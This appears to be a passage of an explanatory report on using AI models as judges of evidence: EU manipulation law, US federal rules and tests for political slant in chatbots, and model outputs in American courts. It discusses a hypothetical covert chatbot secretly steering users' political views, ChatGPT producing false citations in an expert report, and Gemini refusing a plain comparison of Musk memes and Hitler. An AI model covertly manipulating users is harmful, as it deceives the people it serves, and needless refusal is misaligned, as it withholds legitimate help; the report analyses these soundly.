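| Technique | Find false urgency or invented facts in transcripts | Human checks on a sample, and the true facts |
| Objective | Search system prompts and company documents | A decision about what the company or system was aiming at |
| Effect on behaviour | Offer a prediction | An experiment with a control group, or records of what users did |
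| Significant harm | Sort complaints by type | Medical, financial or similar evidence about users |
| Causal link | Very little | A comparison of the system with and without the technique |

Even when a grader correctly identifies a technique, that is not enough to show that the ban applies. The guidelines allow lawful persuasion, including by systems that appeal to emotion but are transparent and give accurate information. An anti-smoking chatbot that truthfully describes lung cancer appeals to fear, so a grader that counts fear appeals might flag it, but the ban would probably not apply.

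Opinion-change experiments have the opposite limitation, because they measure how far people's opinions moved, and accurate information can move opinions as much as manipulation does. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". A regulator also can't tell from an average shift how many people made a different decision. An average shift of 5 points could mean that everybody moved by 5 and nobody changed sides, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. To show distortion, a regulator would do better to count decisions, and to compare a system that uses the technique with one that gives the same information without it.

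A regulator doesn't always need such an experiment, because a likely distortion is enough under EU consumer law. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the AI Act as taking a similar approach. A model's prediction could therefore be useful evidence if the model had a good record of predicting what people do, but being right 59% of the time about Reddit users isn't a good record.

The average consumer is also a poor guide when a system tailors its messages to each user. A message written to exploit one person's gambling debts may persuade almost no one else, so a panel average or a model's general score would make it look harmless. A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Evidence of a violation should come from people with the same vulnerabilities, though researchers can't ethically cause them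 significant harm to measure it.

The covert political chatbot could meet some elements of the ban but not others. Suppose a company offered such a system to the public. A model that read its instructions and transcripts could probably establish that its hidden aim was to change users' views. Because the ban covers objectives as well as effects, the company wouldn't automatically be cleared if those views shifted by only 1 percentage point. But the regulator would still have to show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, which the guidelines describe as physical, psychological, financial or economic. A slight change of opinion about economic policy would be hard to fit into any of those categories, so the chatbot might well escape the ban even if a model judge clearly identified the technique.

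## Political slant in AI models

A chatbot that quietly pushes its users towards one side in politics might escape the EU's ban on manipulation, but its developer could lose US government contracts. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

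The order doesn't specify whose judgment decides whether an answer is neutral. It does specify that developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. A survey of readers could show that a model's answers seem slanted, but not that anyone intended the slant, which may have come from its training data.

### What vendors have to show

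The White House Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased answers.

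None of these has to include a test of political slant. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method. The memo sets no passing score and doesn't require an independent test. Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts.

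The penalties are more definite. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. National security systems are exempt. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless the budget office extends it.

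### Three ways to measure slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then compared pairs of anonymised answers and rated their slant, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

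OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used a model as the grader. OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader looked for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
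- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead compared answers to pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful.

| | Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | OpenAI | Anthropic |
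|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 30 questions | About 500 questions | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| Grader | 10,007 Americans | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Score | Average perceived slant | 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) | Share of pairs the grader calls equally helpful |
| Human check | People are the graders | Reference answers, no reported panel | 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise |
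| Main result | OpenAI's models seemed four times as slanted as Google's | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

OpenAI also applied its grader to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses are not about politics. If one in a hundred were, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate leaves out any bias the grader missed, and OpenAI published no recall figure.

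### One pair of prompts

Suppose somebody asks a model for a persuasive essay in favor of Congress raising the federal minimum wage, and then for one against it. Both essays have three paragraphs. The first cites two studies and describes a cashier who can't pay her rent. The second cites one study, gives no example and ends by conceding that many families struggle.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes the test's technical details and includes its rubric. For a pair of essays, the grader compares evidence and persuasiveness, then answers A (the first is better), B (the second is better) or C (they are similarly helpful). The score depends on the probability the grader gives to C. Refusal and hedging are measured on separate scales from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counts as refusal or hedging.

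| Criterion | Essay for raising it | Essay against raising it | Plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two studies and an example | One study | First is better |
| Persuasiveness | Vivid and confident | Flat, ends with a concession | First is better |
| Even-handedness | | | A 55%, B 3%, C 42%: not even-handed |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | No refusal |
| Opposing perspectives | 1 | 3 | Neither essay counts |

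If the grader had given C a probability of 51%, the pair would have counted as fully even-handed. The published score also ignores which side a model favours. A model that writes a weaker essay for one side in 11% of pairs scores 89%, whether that side is always conservative or each side is affected equally often. The rubric in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring asymmetry from 0 to 2 and recording which side it favours. It would probably give this pair a 1 or 2 for favouring the left.

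OpenAI's grader might find nothing wrong with either essay, because it judges each answer separately and the user asked for one side. Westwood and his colleagues would have asked whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, which tests what a model says when the user doesn't choose a side. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when answering that question.

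### Agreement among models and among people

Anthropic had other models regrade a sample of its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic concluded that the models "were substantially more consistent than human raters".

These percentages are hard to compare because most pairs were even-handed, as Anthropic acknowledges. It reports a kappa of 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which implies a chance agreement of

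$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.92 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} \approx 0.82$$

Anthropic gives no kappa for the human raters. If they also called 90% of pairs even-handed, their chance agreement was 82% and their kappa was only about 0.17. If they called 70% even-handed, their chance agreement was 58% and their kappa was 0.64, which is higher than the two models' kappa. The human exercise was only "similar", so it may have had a different mix of pairs.

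Even if the models were more consistent, they might not be more accurate. Suppose two people each grade 100 pairs, and one gets 7 wrong while the other gets 8 different ones wrong. They agree on 85 pairs, and each grades at least 92 correctly. Now suppose two models both get the same 12 pairs wrong, and each also gets 4 wrong that the other gets right. They agree on 92 pairs, but each grades only 84 correctly.

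Models could easily share errors like this because developers train them on much the same text with similar methods. If that text contains few well-argued conservative essays, several models might overlook the same weaknesses in a conservative essay. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) found a shared error of this kind when models judged news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

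Models sometimes agree with each other only about as much as people do. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had people and models judge the stance of 200 texts, and the average correlation was 0.77 between people and 0.79 between models. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), DeepSeek rated 86.9% of encyclopedia articles neutral and Claude only 25%, but every model judge found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Model judges may therefore be good enough to compare two products even when their absolute scores mean little.

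Some model graders match human coders well. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o's partisanship scores for 250 news segments correlated at 0.92 with those of human coders. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a neutrality judge calibrated on experts' verdicts reached an F1 of 0.86 on new items. However, these studies compared models with research assistants and experts, not the public. Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI couldn't yet predict users' perceptions accurately, and his later essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that models' ratings of political bias often diverge from those of ordinary Americans.

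### Developers grading their own models

Hall objects to both companies' tests because a model may not recognise a bias that it shares, and because the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own models. The objection applies most clearly to OpenAI, whose grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the new models that scored better than their predecessors. OpenAI reports no results from another company's grader.

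Claude ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above itself in Anthropic's results, so it showed no crude favouritism. But Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed, so the company's idea of even-handedness may shape both Claude's grades and the Claude answers being graded. The set-up also helped Claude, because the Claude models ran with standing instructions to be even-handed (a system prompt), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

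GPT-5's regrading is a useful but limited check on Claude's grades. The two graders' even-handedness scores correlated at 0.86, but with only six models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.98. The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or when one side got noticeably better arguments. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on Claude's stricter reading of the rubric.

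Other researchers have handled the conflict of interest in different ways. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reused Anthropic's 1,350 pairs to test models trained on text by one Claude model, and used another Claude model as the grader. It warns that the grader may have favoured the first model's style. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias between countries, used Claude as its judge because none of the models it tested were Anthropic's. The researchers then rescored everything with a Chinese model, GLM-4.7, hid the countries' names to see whether the judge favoured some of them, and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

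A developer can reasonably use its own model to track progress between versions because, as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) explains, a judge's bias largely cancels out of the difference between two scores if it is stable. A government buyer should ask for a grader from another company, which removes the conflict of interest. It should also ask for a replacement test against a panel of people, since another company's grader can still make the errors that all models share. The panel should include both Democrats and Republicans, with separate results for each.

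### A test that changed with its instructions

In 2026 the Washington Post ran a test of chatbots modelled on questions by Westwood and his colleagues. The chatbots had to answer in 30 words, according to *AI politically biased*, Jewish World Review's repost of the Post's article. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.

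*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed its restrictions one after another. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
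| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 graded the answers, so each company's model also graded the other company's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases. Detecting whether an answer mentions both sides is evidently easy for a model.

But mentioning both sides is a low standard. When the graders looked for any preference between the sides, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's leaned left. These percentages appear to describe the same 95 answers per model as the last row of the table, so GPT-5.5 looks mostly balanced or mostly slanted depending on the scoring rule. The Post's 30-word limit was also less arbitrary than the replication suggests. It shows which argument a model includes when it has room for only one, although few people ask for answers that short.

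Removing fringe questions involves a political judgment too. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. This excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The rule is sensible, but it uses current party opinion to determine which views merit consideration.

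### Perceived fairness, equal treatment or accuracy

The tests disagree partly because they define neutrality differently. By one definition, an answer is neutral if the typical citizen sees it as neutral. The best argument for this is that questions such as whether to keep the death penalty have no correct answer to measure against, and a source that people consider biased can't serve as common ground. But if 70% of the country is on one side of an issue, the typical citizen is too, and may not notice what offends the other 30%.

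Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a definition that gives both sides equal weight. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. They first discard every answer that another one beats with one side without losing approval from the other. From the remaining set $\mathcal{P}$, they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

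$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The study tested this on 20 issues with 7,434 Americans, using questions from Reddit. Besides the models' default answers, it included balanced ones that GPT-5.4 was asked to write, with a paragraph for each side.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
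| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Balanced answer by GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Grok is the most neutral of the five models if judged only by the gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval, but both sides gave Claude's answers higher approval on average. Grok also favoured liberals on some issues and conservatives on others, which its small overall gap doesn't show. The balanced answer did best on 60% of issues, but on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower (out of 100) for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

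A second definition is equal treatment, which Anthropic's test measures. The great advantage of this definition is that nobody has to decide which side is right or keep polling the public, and supporters of either party can expect equally good help. But somebody must still decide which views get equal treatment. Hall recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini wouldn't say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more.

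The third definition is accuracy. People often ask chatbots for facts, and a false answer isn't fair just because it pleases both parties. But accuracy can't settle disputes about values, and it may conflict with perceived neutrality. The LessWrong post cites Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models trained only for truthfulness tended to lean modestly left.

If a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate, one model might say yes and summarise the evidence, while another might give equal space to people who deny it. The first answer is more accurate, but the second treats the two sides more equally. A survey could favour either, depending on how many people think the first answer sounds partisan. Stray and colleagues avoid this conflict by asking about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, instead of whether climate change is happening.

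Grok's results show how much the choice of test can matter. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test in November 2025, above both Claude models. But in a survey by Hall and his colleagues late that summer, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. The versions and settings may have differed, but both results could be right, since Anthropic tested whether the model helps both sides and the survey measured how people perceived the model's own answers.

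Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that perfect neutrality is impossible, partly because a moderate position is also a political position. The federal rules still require both neutrality and truthfulness, but do not specify which takes priority when they conflict or how to measure either. A vendor whose model writes equally good essays for both parties but leans left in its own answers could submit only the essay results, and an agency could accept them without asking any member of the public.

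## Model judgments as evidence in US courts

A litigant who offers a model's judgment in court faces an opponent with reason to challenge it, whereas a federal agency may accept a vendor's own test of its chatbot. The main basis for a challenge is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses. Most witnesses testify about what they saw or heard, but experts may also give opinions. Jurors can find it hard to tell a sound opinion from a confident one, so the judge first decides whether they should hear the opinion.

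*Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2023), a ruling in a copyright dispute between Thomson Reuters and the AI company Ross Intelligence, summarizes the requirements for admitting expert testimony. The expert must be qualified and use a reliable method, and the testimony must fit the case, meaning that it helps answer a question the court has to decide. The side offering the expert must show that these requirements are more likely than not met. A judge who admits the testimony doesn't endorse it, and the jury can still reject it.

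### Applying the Daubert factors to a model

The Supreme Court explained in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) how judges should assess the reliability of an expert's method. They should consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. A method can pass without satisfying every one of these factors.

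A model judge is easy to test in principle, because an expert can run it on any number of questions. But developers of the leading commercial models don't publish a full list of their training data. If an expert validates a model on 100 published consumer surveys and it correctly predicts the results of nearly all of them, the surveys may have been in its training data, and the opposing party can't check. The expert can avoid this problem by testing the model on new, unpublished surveys.

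Peer review helps less than the number of papers on model judges suggests. For example, a paper on how well GPT-4o grades news summaries provides little evidence of whether a later model can judge consumer confusion.

An error rate belongs to a model and a prompt together. As the Reddit experiment showed, a change of prompt can quadruple the share of messages that a model calls persuasive. An expert can exploit this sensitivity, even without meaning to. Suppose a model isn't good enough for the job, but each wording of the prompt has a 5% chance of passing a validation test by luck. If the results are independent, an expert who tries 20 wordings has a

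$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

chance of finding at least one that passes. The remedy is to choose the wording on one set of items and measure the error rate on another. An opponent should also ask to see every prompt the expert tried, including the ones that didn't make it into the report.

No accepted protocol exists for prompting a model for use in court. An expert could write one for the case, fixing the model version, the prompt, the settings and the number of runs before looking at the disputed material. But even with a perfect record, the other side can't repeat the work if the developer has withdrawn the model, which often happens before a lawsuit ends. An expert can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy for the other side to examine, which may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

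General acceptance depends on who counts as the relevant experts. AI researchers routinely use model judges to compare chatbots, but a different profession designs surveys for trademark trials, and the Brattle consultants advised using synthetic surveys only for planning. The question is especially important in the state courts of New York and several other states, which still follow the older rule from *Frye v. United States* (1923) that makes general acceptance the central test.

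### The Mosaic litigation

A pending California case may show how a federal judge applies these ideas to a model judge. In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors accuse the AI company MosaicML and its parent, Databricks, of using their books without permission. They want damages, an injunction and the destruction of infringing works, according to *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, an account by their lawyers at Saveri Law Firm. MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, a large collection of pirated books, and another set of books, the RedPajama subset.

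Databricks tried to keep its later model, DBRX, out of the case. It argued that the authors had accused it only of copying books early in the model's development, not for training. Breyer (2026), the judge's order of 21 April, let the claims proceed because the complaint connected the copying to DBRX. Evidence would have to show how close the connection was.

Part of that evidence concerns memorisation, which is whether a model has stored its training texts closely enough to reproduce them. On 1 July, Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (2026) reported that the defendants had objected to a witness who used ChatGPT to assess this. They argued that language models have serious limitations, and that prompting one and "parroting" its outputs doesn't make somebody an expert. The plaintiffs, who are authors, replied in August that their witness was an expert in training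 and using language models and easily met the standard for admission. According to Mealey's *Authors* (2026), they said that his use of a model for testing was no reason to exclude his opinion that an AI model had memorised their works and styles.

Neither report names the witness, gives his prompts or describes how he checked ChatGPT's answers. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) lists motions to exclude Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley but does not identify which of them used the model. Judge Breyer moved the hearing on the motions from 30 October to 18 December. He will also consider whether either side should win without a trial. He has not yet ruled on the experts.

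The word "parroting" refers to an established objection. American courts don't let an expert merely repeat somebody else's opinion, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who formed it. ChatGPT can't testify, so a witness who merely repeats its conclusions creates the same problem. The authors can answer that experts routinely rely on instruments, as a chemist does when a machine separates the compounds in a blood sample. But the chemist can show how the machine performs on samples of known composition, so the authors' argument is only as strong as the witness's validation of the model.

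How much validation he needs depends on what ChatGPT had to judge. Detecting word-for-word memorisation doesn't require a model judge, because a researcher can give DBRX the opening of a passage and use simple software to compare what it writes next with the book. Deciding whether an output paraphrases a passage or imitates an author's style takes judgment, and a model judge may find a resemblance between any two thrillers.

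The witness would therefore need a control, as in a trademark survey. Suppose ChatGPT finds a strong resemblance to the author in 30 of 100 outputs that DBRX wrote from the openings of books in its training data. It also finds one in 24 of 100 outputs written from the openings of similar books published after the training ended. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

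$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100} + \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{100}} \approx 12 \text{ points}$$

This result would be very weak evidence of memorisation, even though 30% sounds impressive without the control.

An opinion about style also has to be relevant to the case. Imitating an author's style isn't infringement in itself, but under the theory of market dilution, it could weaken a fair use defence if the imitations reduce sales of the originals. The authors' lawyers have also filed a notice about a disputed research paper on dilution, according to *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

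### Experts who used chatbots in other ways

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal court in New York considered a much more limited use of ChatGPT. The plaintiff claimed that the head of a splitting maul, an axe-like tool, came off its handle because of a defective design. After writing his report, the plaintiff's expert asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle, and its answer matched his opinion. The court let him testify because he had decades of relevant experience and the judge saw little risk that ChatGPT had affected his judgment.

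The *Ferlito* ruling offers little support for the witness in the Mosaic case, because the expert in *Ferlito* would have reached the same opinion without ChatGPT. For the same reason, ChatGPT's agreement added almost nothing to the evidence. ChatGPT may have repeated standard advice the expert already knew.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York state court case over a family trust, a damages expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot on three court computers how much $250,000 invested in a certain fund would have grown to over a certain period. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. They differ by only about 0.3%, but a calculation like this should have one answer. The judge ruled that lawyers must tell the court before they offer AI-generated evidence, so that the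 court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

An expert who doesn't check a chatbot's work can damage the whole case. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a Utah lawsuit over an anaesthesia practice's bills to Medicare and Medicaid. The plaintiff's expert had used ChatGPT to generate his report, which was full of misquotations and false citations. The plaintiff's side found out only when the expert testified under oath before trial. It then tried to replace him, while the defendants asked the court to exclude him and impose sanctions. Questioning the expert exposed the errors, but there would have been nobody to question if the model's output had been submitted without an expert.

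### Proposed Rule 707

A party can already try to offer a model's output without an expert. The output must be relevant, and the party must show that the system produces accurate results, but Rule 702, which sets the reliability requirements for expert opinions, by its terms applies to witnesses. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to address this gap. It would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if that evidence would fall under Rule 702 when given by a witness. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

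The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) recommended in May 2025 that the judiciary publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department, which has a seat on the committee, cast the only vote against. The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, and the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

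Some critics thought the rule covered too much. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice made this argument on behalf of plaintiffs' lawyers in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, complained that "machine" was so vague that a computer printout would literally be machine-generated evidence (WLF (2026)). This is a fair criticism of the phrase but a weaker one of the rule, because Rule 702 wouldn't cover evidence like a printout of somebody's emails if it came from a witness.

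The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department argued in a 13-page letter, which included a flowchart, that existing rules already apply to AI evidence. It also predicted that the rule would create problems "where few problems currently exist".

Some also worried that a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to use experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is convincing on the law, since the proposal would add a requirement and remove none. But a rule that sets out how to admit such evidence might still encourage parties to offer it. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026) says that Roth's suggestions seemed especially influential.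 One was to replace "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would answer the objection about printouts. Civil and criminal lawyers also warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value, which is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's view that there are few problems to solve.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June the committee's parent body sent the draft back for revision and further study, alongside separate work on deepfakes in court. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort.

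Even if it is adopted one day, Rule 707 would cover only some of the ways in which a model's judgment can influence a case:

| Who uses the model | Reliability test | What the opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who relies on its answers | Rule 702 | Question the expert and demand the prompts |
| A party that offers its output without an expert | A showing that the system is accurate; Rule 707 would add Rule 702's requirements | Challenge the output, with no expert to question |
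| A judge who consults it about the meaning of a word | None | Often nothing until the judge has ruled |

### Judges who ask models about ordinary meaning

American courts normally give an undefined word in a statute or contract its ordinary meaning. This is a human-perception standard because it depends on how ordinary readers understand the word. However, judges rarely ask ordinary readers and instead rely on dictionaries, earlier cases and their own sense of the language.

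Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggested adding language models to that list. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline wanted his insurer to defend him in a lawsuit over an injury. Coverage seemed to depend on whether the work was "landscaping", which the policy didn't define. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, then asked whether installing the trampoline counted. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered that it could. The court ruled for the insurer on another ground, so the answers did not affect the outcome. Newsom described the experiment in a concurring opinion and proposed that judges consider models as one source among several.

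He mainly argued that developers train these models on vast amounts of everyday writing, so their output should be a good guide to how ordinary people use words. He acknowledged that models can produce false information and that the data may leave out people who write little online. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that raters like, so a chatbot's answers don't simply reflect how people write.

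Newsom returned to the subject later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody. Dictionaries define the two words separately but not the phrase. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The 30 answers varied in wording but shared a core meaning, using physical force or a physical device to limit somebody's movement. He found the small variations reassuring, because ordinary people wouldn't all define the phrase identically either.

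But 30 answers from three models are not like answers from 30 readers, because much of the variation within a model comes from randomness in how it picks words rather than from differences between people. For example, the models Patel and colleagues tested varied far less than people did on how much notice a landlord should give. A definition also leaves open the harder question of whether it fits the facts of a case. Readers might all accept the models' definition of "physically restrained" and still disagree about whether a gun pointed from across a counter meets it.

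### Comparing models with lay readers

Kevin Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) gave researchers a good benchmark for ordinary meaning. In his experiments, more than 2,800 English speakers answered questions such as whether a bicycle or a skateboard is a vehicle. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams used these results to test GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024). They ran each prompt 100 times to get a distribution of answers to compare with the human one.

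Some of their prompts failed. The one that worked best asked about beliefs and had the model answer on a scale. They could identify it because they had a survey of how people answered about vehicles. A judge who asks about "landscaping" has no such survey and can't tell a good prompt from a bad one by looking at the model's answer. The good prompt might carry over to other words, but somebody would have to test it on several words with known human answers.

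Later experiments give more reason for caution. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a completely different conclusion about what a legal text covered. The models' judgments correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), also found that the results depended heavily on the prompt, the model and how researchers turned its output into an answer. Newer models may do better, but Newsom used models of roughly the same generation as those tested.

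Dictionaries have not passed such a test either. In Tobia's experiments, people who judged from a dictionary definition often classified objects differently from people who relied on their own understanding of the word. An imperfect model could still improve on what judges do now. Finding out would require applying the model and the dictionary to the same disputed cases and measuring which comes closer to a panel of readers' judgments of those cases.

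### Why a judge's query escapes scrutiny

Newsom did not have to defend his ChatGPT prompt about trampolines under oath, as an expert witness would have, because the rules of evidence govern what the parties present, while judges may do their own research on questions of law, such as the meaning of a statute. Judges also consult dictionaries without a *Daubert* hearing, but a lawyer can look up the same dictionary entry and argue that the judge misread it. A chatbot's answer depends on how the question was worded, which the lawyer may never learn.

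The exemption is also limited, because judges may investigate the law on their own but generally not the facts of a case. Whether consumers would confuse two brands is a question of fact, so a judge who privately asked a model about it would have a much weaker justification than Newsom had.

*Ross v. United States* (2025), an animal cruelty case, shows how easily a private query can miss the legal question. The owner had left a dog in a parked car on a hot day, and the judges of the District of Columbia's highest court disagreed about whether common knowledge was enough to prove the danger. Judge Joshua Deahl, in dissent, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions was harmful, and the answer was yes. But his question did not address what ordinary people know, which was the issue in dispute. A model trained on veterinary advice could give the correct answer even if most people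 were unaware of the danger. An opposing lawyer would probably have pointed this out if an expert had asked the same question.

Both judges published their queries, so readers could criticise the wording. Repeating the queries is harder, because Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini when the *Snell* opinion came out. Other uses of AI in judges' chambers can stay hidden unless something goes wrong. In October 2025, federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI tools to help draft orders. The judges had withdrawn those orders after lawyers noticed serious errors.

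A judge who wants to consult a model could send the parties the prompt, the model version and all the answers before ruling. If that had happened in *Snell*, the insurer's lawyers could have asked ChatGPT whether a person who installs trampolines is a landscaper, and shown the court whether the new wording changed the answer.
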